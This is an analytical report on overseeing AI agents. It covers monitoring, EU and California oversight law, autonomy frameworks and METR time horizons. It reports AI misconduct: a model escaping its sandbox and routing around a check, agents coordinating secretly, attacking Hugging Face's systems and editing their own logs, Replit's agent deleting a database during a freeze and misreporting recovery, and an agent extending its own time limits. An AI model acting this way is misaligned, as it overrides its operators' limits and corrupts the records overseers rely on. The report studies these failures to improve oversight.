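OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark, training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its sandbox, then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

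In another case, an automated check blocked the model, which then tried to get the same result through steps the check wouldn't flag. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which matters when an instruction sets a limit, such as "only post this on Slack".

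OpenAI paused internal use of the model. OpenAI added tests based on the failures, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

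OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, without giving numbers, and that all the ones they missed were of low severity. That rating seems a little low for one of the missed actions, a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

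OpenAI says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It has also been tuning the monitor to interrupt less often. That is reasonable, since people learn to dismiss frequent false alarms, but it may also cause the monitor to miss more problems.

### When agents work together

OpenAI's monitor follows one agent's session, but the second incident involved hundreds of agents. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. METR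 concluded that these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that the designers had unintentionally made impossible.

A reviewer who read one agent's record carefully might have noticed a problem, because some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. It would have been much harder to see how the work was organised. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information, and to someone reading only one such record, the agent might look like it was just doing badly. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of them. METR picked 30 agent records at random, and nine showed work that came directly or indirectly from that agent.

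Reading all 70,000 messages at 20 seconds each would have taken one person almost ten 40-hour weeks, but the attack began about three days after the first message. Counting the messages between agents would have been more useful than reading them, because the expected number was zero.

The investigators had the same difficulty afterwards. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it values at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where noted.

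METR also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An organisation therefore needs at least one log that its agents can't edit.

### Sampling, exception reports and AI monitors

People can check a random sample of actions instead of all of them, which works better for finding repeated mistakes than for preventing one-off accidents. Reviewing 5% of the twenty agents' 1,000 hourly actions takes one person about 17 minutes an hour. She has only a 5% chance of seeing a single disastrous action, but if an agent makes the same mistake twenty times, she has about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

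She may learn very little from sampling a single action out of a long task, so it is better to read fewer tasks from start to finish. METR's nine out of 30 suggests that even a small sample can reveal widespread coordination, but METR sampled only agents that had used the message board. A sample from all the agents in the test would have contained far fewer such agents.

Exception reports show people only the cases that break a rule or look unusual. In what Microsoft calls the "orchestrator" pattern, one person runs several agents and reviews the exceptions they raise. This saves the most time, but it catches a problem only if somebody anticipated it or the agent recognises it. A day without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that the rules missed a problem.

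Exceptions also take longer to review than routine actions. If the software flags 2% of the 1,000 actions and each takes three minutes to investigate, reviewing them is a full-time job. The reports are more useful if somebody also looks for common causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically log incidents of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth. An office could do the same on a smaller scale. If the bookings agent keeps cancelling the wrong course, for instance, staff could find out why rather than just restoring the course each time.

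Only an AI monitor can read everything as it happens. OpenAI's experience is the best argument for using one, because a person would struggle to follow a task that runs for days. But the model's conduct was fairly easy to detect once a monitor read the whole record. In the case where the model tried to get past the check, its messages to the user openly described what it was doing, so a model that concealed its aims would be a harder test for a monitor.

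The monitor may also miss the same problems as the agent, particularly if both use models from the same company. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful sequences and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If half of the first monitor's misses are cases that the second always misses too, at least 5% will get past both. Buying the second monitor from a different company may help, but it gives another supplier access to the records, and models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

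Agents may also produce records that mislead the monitor. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents looked for ways to alter their own records because they expected an automated scorer to read them. They were wrong, but in a company that uses an AI monitor, software would be reading the records. This is a strong reason to give the monitor a log from a gateway or another system outside the agents' control.

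Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the actual state of the files and systems with what the user wanted, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. Ordinary software can often do this. Before the mail system releases a message about the Leeds course, a short script could check that every address appears in the Leeds spreadsheet. This check would have stopped all forty emails to York, though it would not catch errors in the spreadsheet itself.

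## Who is responsible, and what does the law require of overseers?

If an agent emails forty people in York to say their course has moved when it hasn't, the training company has to fix the mistake, and it probably can't blame the software. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

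Ordinary law of this kind mostly applies after something has gone wrong. A few newer laws require an organisation to have a human overseer in place beforehand. Their requirements depend mainly on what the AI is used for, not on how independently it works, so an organisation may have fewer legal duties when it runs an agent unattended all night than when it uses a simple tool to rank CVs.

### The EU's rules for builders and deployers

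The European Union's AI Act has detailed oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended to July 2026, sets out the duties of the builder, which the Act calls the provider. The builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

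- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

The requirement that a person be able to stop the system is demanding for an agent, which may be halfway through a payment run when somebody stops it. The duty to be aware of automation bias is weaker, because a reviewer can know about the problem and still accept a wrong suggestion.

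The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, an organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before using such a system on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the builder and the authorities.

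Suppose a recruiter receives 400 applications and her software shortlists ten. Article 14 requires the software to let her override the list, and Article 26 requires her employer to give her the authority to do so. But to find out whether the software rejected a good candidate, she would have to look at the other 390 applications, which would take 13 hours at two minutes each. The "necessary support" that the law requires presumably includes time, but the law doesn't specify how much, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many organisations treat an organisational chart as sufficient evidence of oversight.

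Employers do not have to follow these two articles yet. The articles were due to apply to recruitment and similar uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one reason for the amendment was that the technical standards meant to help builders comply were late.

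### Which office work is high-risk?

The Act's annex of high-risk uses includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* explains that employment is included because AI systems used there can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights. The annex also covers AI that helps a judge research the law and apply it to a case, but not AI that does the same for a lawyer.

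The European Commission's *Employment*, a guide with worked examples, shows where the line falls:

| Use of AI | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants from their CVs | High-risk | The ranking influences who makes the shortlist |
| Allocating a law firm's cases by scoring lawyers on hours and responsiveness | High-risk | It affects their working conditions and careers |
| Scheduling job interviews | Exempt | It is purely logistical and plays no part in selection |
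| Confirming that an applicant belongs to the bar | Exempt | It gives a factual answer to a narrow question |
| Suggesting flights and hotels for business trips | Not covered | It doesn't evaluate staff or affect their careers |

The exemptions cover uses that fall within a listed area but perform only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural one. They don't apply if the system profiles people. Employers also can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. (The guidelines were published for consultation in May 2026, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker.) In one of the Commission's examples, a person formally reviews background checks on applicants, but the software's risk scores still heavily influence who gets through.

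Most office work is outside the list, so Articles 14 and 26 normally don't apply to drafting a contract, analysing sales, writing software or moving a first-aid course, even when an agent does the whole job.

General-purpose tools can easily become high-risk, though. In the Commission's examples, an assistant that organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt. But a recruiter who asks it which five applicants look best is using it to evaluate people, as was the HR manager who asked Copilot to rank her staff for redundancy. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a tool's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the builder's duties as well, which an ordinary employer would struggle to meet.

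One duty applies to deployers of any AI system. The Act originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to support its development. A short course on how chatbots make mistakes might be enough.

### Decisions made by software alone

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts some automated decisions. *Article 22*, as reproduced by the DPO Centre, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

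The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If any human involvement were enough to escape it, a company could simply pay somebody to click "confirm". The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that a decision is solely automated if no person participates in a meaningful and active way. Britain's replacement for Article 22 makes "meaningful human involvement" the explicit test (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score, even if the lender formally makes the final decision.

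A tool that ranks job applicants remains high-risk under the AI Act even if an employer adds a human reviewer, and the reviewer must have proper training and authority. Under the GDPR, however, meaningful human review takes the decision out of Article 22 altogether. Employers therefore have a reason to add a reviewer and overstate how meaningful her review is.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi, which welcomed this. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that existing rules remain in force until lawmakers agree on a final text.

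California is more specific about what the reviewer must do. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law, effective 1 July 2027, on decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output.

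The reviewer can corroborate a result with the data that produced it or with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Suppose software recommends dismissing a clerk because it counted her sick leave as idle time. A manager who checks the same activity records will find the same low activity figure and may think he has corroborated the result. If he asks her supervisor, he will learn that she was ill.

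The law is also fairly narrow. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a bill vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments too. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which won't deter a large company much, although officials who sue can also seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

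None of these laws was designed mainly for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) specifically for agents. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, to divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved, and to decide which actions need human approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour. Under these suggestions, the training coordinator's email would need approval, but changing a spreadsheet with a backup might not.

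The framework also recommends training reviewers to spot common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight works, because reviewers get tired and trust the machine too much. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, has issued more detailed guidance for finance. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes two documents in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times). MAS's guidelines on AI risk ask financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risks and their use of AI. Its Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework covers how a bank can authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them to a person.

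MAS's guidelines aren't law, but the authority can consider how well a bank follows them when assessing its risk, so banks tend to take them seriously. The framework for agents seems to be guidance too. Pan thinks a large transfer to a new recipient may need human judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. His company sells software to banks and would benefit if they used more agents, but he also thinks a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls.

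### The moral crumple zone

Assigning a person to oversee a system can also make her the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if she had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but the automation had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

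Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use AI agents, arguing that users may remain formally accountable while no longer seeing how the agent made its decisions. Approval prompts can make this worse because they leave a record of the user's approval. If the coordinator approves "Send message to 40 recipients", the log will show that she authorised the email, but not that the prompt hid the addresses.

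The lawyers whom courts sanctioned for citing invented cases were not in a moral crumple zone, because they could have looked the cases up and had plenty of time to do it. A fair test is whether the person blamed could have prevented the failure with the information, time and controls she had.

An incident in July 2025 is a harder case. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit and posting about it online. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted his production database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

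Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it was only text in a conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. The agent could still delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. It also offered Lemkin a refund.

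These changes suggest that Replit was better placed than Lemkin to prevent the deletion. An experienced programmer might have kept the live database away from the agent, but Replit sold its tool partly to people who weren't programmers. Lemkin was in the position Elish describes, except that Replit accepted much of the blame. An ordinary employee who loses her company's customer database may take more of the blame herself, especially if she can't make her case to thousands of followers as Lemkin could.

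Passi and Singh think builders and deployers should share responsibility. They recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. They also want deployers to have independent reviews, clear procedures for reporting failures and access to incident records. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires some of this, but only for high-risk systems.

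### When the clock starts

Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly. A company may take much longer to discover what an agent has done, and the people affected can't protect themselves until somebody tells them. Article 26 requires a deployer to report a serious incident immediately, but only once it has identified one. Under the GDPR, which also covers ordinary office tools, an organisation normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. Accidental deletion can count as a breach, as can a leak.

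A problem can go undiscovered for longer than it then takes to report. Microsoft's notice about Copilot and the confidential emails, for instance, came at least 13 days after the problem began. An organisation that rarely checks its agents will find problems later and so report them later, possibly without missing a deadline. Article 26's duty to monitor should help, but again only for high-risk uses.

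### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green (2022) makes a more basic objection to laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Such policies can therefore do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that buys an unreliable risk score can tell critics that a trained official makes the final decision. If the official follows a bad score, the agency can blame her instead of asking why it bought the software.

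Green wrote before office agents existed, and about government decisions such as those in criminal justice and welfare. But the low catch rates researchers have since measured support his first point. His second point applies to any employer that responds to worries about an AI tool by announcing that a human is in the loop.

A weak reviewer can still be better than none. She may stop a few harmful actions, and someone who has lost a job needs a person with the authority to hear an appeal, even if that person would have missed the original mistake. Abolishing the duty of oversight would remove these benefits without improving the software.

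A better reply is to require evidence that the oversight works, and Green proposes a version of this. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show empirically that people can oversee it as planned. The public would review the agency's case before it could go ahead. If the evidence showed that officials accept most bad scores, the agency could no longer use their presence as a defence.

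Green also asks for a justification of the algorithm itself, because testing the reviewers would not answer the whole objection. If a company ranks staff for redundancy by their sickness records, the ranking is unfair even when its reviewers catch every arithmetic error.

None of the rules described here clearly requires proof that reviewers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest. It requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and the builder's technical documentation must assess the oversight measures needed. A regulator might interpret this as requiring tests with real reviewers, but the text sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and the duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. That could mean showing that a reviewer's involvement was meaningful, but not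 how many errors she catches.

Under California's law, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This is stricter than accepting the employer's word, but a manager could corroborate a hundred dismissals without ever finding a mistake and still satisfy it. IMDA's recommendation to audit human oversight is closer to what Green wants, but it is voluntary.

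## What schemes already match oversight to capability?

The law mostly leaves organisations to decide how closely they check an AI tool. Researchers and companies have proposed several schemes that could help with this decision. The schemes are based on different factors, such as the user's role, the kind of work, the agent's abilities, or the abilities of the person checking it.

To compare these schemes, suppose the training company has an agent that reads 200 customer emails a day, drafts replies and sends them. Most are about parking or start times, and a few are refund requests. One is from a nursery asking whether a one-day course meets its legal duties. The agent wrongly replies that it does.

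### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. This makes autonomy a choice by the builder and not simply a result of capability. A very capable agent can ask before every action, while one that can only use a calculator can run all day with nobody watching. Their five levels take their names from the user's role. For the customer emails, they might work like this:

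- **Operator:** An employee writes the replies and asks the agent for help when she wants it.
- **Collaborator:** She and the agent share the inbox, and she can take over any of its replies.
- **Consultant:** The agent runs the inbox and asks for her views, for instance on how to treat late cancellations.
- **Approver:** The agent sends most replies itself. It asks her only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential, such as paying a refund.
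- **Observer:** The agent sends everything. She can read its log, but her only control is an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues think the operator level suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver level suits large numbers of low-stakes decisions. That division is sensible, but it is hard to apply when the nursery's question arrives in the same inbox as the questions about parking. At the approver level, the agent would have to recognise that the reply to the nursery is consequential, and Feng and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem.

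Approving an agent's decisions is also difficult. Mitchell and colleagues object that descriptions of the user's changing role leave out the mental effort each role takes. An approver has to judge every decision as an expert would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. Feng and colleagues accept that a simple approval may add little safety. They consider an agent that needs simple approval to earn money about as risky as one that can earn it without approval.

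It isn't clear who the user is in this case. Feng and colleagues define her as whoever first requests the agent's services. Read literally, that could be the nursery, which is in no position to approve the answer to its own question. The names of the levels can also confuse buyers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several autonomy scales, including one in which the "consultant" is the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it. A seller who advertises a consultant-level agent could therefore mean a fairly passive tool or one that takes the initiative.

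Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, with which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, they suggest having it attempt a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a person, until its success rate passes a threshold, which they don't specify. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Because the person helps only when the agent asks, the test would be weak at finding mistakes the agent doesn't notice, like the nursery reply.

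The proposal's most useful rule is that a certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings change. If the training company let its email agent pay refunds, the agent would need a new certificate. An employer can apply the same rule without certificates by reviewing its checks whenever an agent gains a new permission. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones.

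### The work and the agent

Microsoft bases its scheme on the work to be done, and describes four patterns of working with AI that it first saw in programming. An author does the work while the AI makes suggestions, and an editor reviews the AI's drafts. A director hands over a whole task and judges the result, while an orchestrator runs several agents at once. According to Microsoft, the choice of pattern for a piece of work depends "less on importance and more on how clearly it's defined". Work is ready for a director or orchestrator if it has a clear specification, a measurable standard of quality, and feedback that doesn't need a person at every step.

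Microsoft also tells managers to identify the smallest unit of work that a person must approve. For the email agent, this could be each reply, each day's replies, or only the rules the agent follows.

This is probably the most practical of the schemes, because it makes a manager ask whether anybody can tell a good result from a bad one. Software can check an answer about parking against the list of venues, so the agent could send it unreviewed. No such check exists for a reply to an angry complaint, so an employee should edit it.

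But a task's importance matters more than Microsoft allows. The nursery's question could seem ready for a director because it is clearly defined and has a right answer, yet a wrong answer might leave the nursery without anyone properly trained to help a choking child. A good automatic check would catch the error whatever the stakes, but somebody at the training company has to write the check, and if she misunderstands the law, the wrong answer will pass every time. Microsoft, which sells agents, does warn that quality problems "compound silently" when organisations hand over work too early.

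Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate the agent itself on four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is its capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is its power to affect its environment, goal complexity is how hard its goals are to plan and balance, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which builds agents.)

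| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Rating systems on several scales avoids some of the mistakes of rating them on autonomy alone, such as watching AlphaGo more closely than the early ChatGPT because it is more autonomous, even though it can only affect a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for agents with little autonomy, and continuous monitoring with a way to override them for highly autonomous ones. Agents with high efficacy need stronger safety measures. Agents with complex goals may need more human involvement, because it is harder to verify that they did what people wanted.

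The email agent doesn't fit the efficacy scale well. The scale distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where people turn the agent's output into effects. The agent's emails leave the company without a person's help, so "mediated" doesn't fit, but they aren't physical either. A rating of 3, the same as Claude with tools, seems about right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the scale needs refinement and mention reversibility as a possible addition, which would help with emails.

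A bigger limitation is that the ratings describe the whole agent. The same agent answers the nursery and the person asking about parking, so the company can't use the ratings to decide which reply to check more carefully.

### Whether the overseer can do the job

Two other schemes examine the conditions for good oversight. Passi and Singh name four components: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. They argue that builders concentrate on intervention, adding pause buttons and approval steps, even though it depends on the other three. The employee at the training company can stop a bad reply only if she knows which questions the agent gets wrong, can see what it is about to send, and has a way to hold it back.

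Control also has to work in practice. Passi and Singh describe a test of Sakana AI's system for automating research, in which testers set time limits on its experiments. When experiments ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

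- **Causal power:** She can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work isn't enough, and neither is merely watching.
- **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about the risk and about what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** She can decide what to do and carry it out. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risk.

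Knowledge and observation roughly make up epistemic access, and control and intervention roughly make up causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions are useful additions. If the training company pays its employee a bonus for clearing the inbox by noon, she may have all the knowledge and control she needs and still approve the nursery reply. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs. It suggests that motivating work could encourage good intentions, though designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflict of interest.

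Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. An employee who takes the blame despite lacking one of them is in a moral crumple zone.

Both schemes are good at exposing oversight that exists only on paper, but neither determines how much oversight a task needs. An employee who meets every condition could reasonably read all 200 replies or only ten.

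### Who, what, when and at what threshold?

Applied to the email agent, the five schemes give these answers:

| Scheme | Who checks? | What do they check? | When? | At what threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user, who is hard to identify here | Consequential actions, at the approver level | Before the action | Undefined |
| Microsoft | The person directing the agent | The smallest unit that needs sign-off | Depends on the pattern | Clear, measurable work, but no figures |
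| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Whoever the agent acts for | The agent's behaviour as a whole | From periodic review to continuous monitoring | Ratings, without a fixed amount of checking for each |
| Passi and Singh | Someone with time, training, authority and expertise | The agent's method as well as its results | Before, during and after the work | None |
| Sterz and colleagues | Someone who meets the four conditions | Whatever affects the risk | In time to reduce it | "Sufficient" for the context |

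The schemes are weakest in the threshold column. A manager could follow all five and still not know whether to review every refund, only refunds above £50, or one reply in twenty. She also wouldn't know what error rate should make her review more. Most of the schemes, though, were written to describe agents or overseers, and a single threshold wouldn't suit every office.

### What a time horizon measures

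Managers might want to fill the gap with a measure of capability, and give an agent more freedom once it scores high enough. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, which METR uses to track progress. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long they take. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The agent's estimated chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%.

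The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A customer service manager would want a rate much higher than 80%, since an agent that is right 80% of the time would send 40 wrong replies a day.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A rough estimate is possible from METR's curve, which assumes a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of task length and the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are even at 50% and four to one at 80%, so for Opus 4.5 each fourfold improvement in the odds cuts the task length by a factor of about 11. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, which takes a little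 over three such cuts and reduces the horizon from nearly five hours to about seven seconds. This is only an extrapolation, and the real figure could be very different, but it shows that an agent with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours isn't necessarily reliable on a five-minute email.

### Why it makes a poor trigger

METR warns that an agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent can safely work by itself. The name could lead a manager to leave an agent with a five-hour horizon alone for five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

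An average also doesn't show which tasks fail. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which third a task was in could check some results lightly and refuse to delegate others, but the horizon alone doesn't provide that information.

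The tasks also differ from much office work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the differences, which includes that software can score every task automatically and that mistakes are punished in very few of them. A customer email can't be unsent, and nobody scores it automatically. Witkin concludes that the measure is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too harsh, since programming is knowledge work too, but the objection is a good one for customer emails.

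Newer evidence supports this. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that capabilities are still growing exponentially in some areas, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He says that the length of tasks agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

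Time horizons for individual models are also uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous blogger, calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human task times had a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people.

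Measured time horizons can also change when the test tasks change. When METR introduced a larger task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from a little over two hours to about three and a half (METR, 2026). A company that had promised to relax its checks at three hours would have done so because of the new tasks, even though GPT-5 itself hadn't changed.

Equal increases in time horizon don't mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

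By May 2026, the strongest models were too capable for the measure, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update addresses this with longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concludes that the capabilities it studies are getting harder to measure.

The overall trend is more robust than any single value. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% whichever assumptions he varied. A rising trend is a good reason for an employer to retest its agents on its own work, but it doesn't justify changing how the employer checks them without that retest.

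### Does a more capable agent need less checking?

Even with a perfect measure of capability, it would be unclear whether a more capable agent should get less oversight or more. The argument for less is that a better agent makes fewer mistakes, so a reviewer spends more of her time confirming good work. Her changes may also make the work worse. Feng and colleagues accept that some material is so complex that a person who steps in could introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

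Anthropic goes further and claims that models can already handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is that the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were learning to trust an ability the models already had. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments, according to The Decoder, but all three companies earn more when people delegate more.

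Anthropic contrasts the longest stretches, at about 42 minutes, with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. It acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long tasks take people and tests agents without user interruptions or real consequences. The gap may mostly reflect Claude's speed, since it could do a five-hour task in about 42 minutes if it works seven times as fast as a person. METR's figure also allows the agent to fail half the time, which few employers would accept. At 80% success, the horizon was 27 minutes of human work, which leaves even less room for an overhang in the longest sessions.

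Most stretches are far shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds, so some users could probably delegate more, though many may only have small jobs to do. Anthropic calls for better ways to monitor agents after release, and doesn't conclude that oversight is unnecessary.

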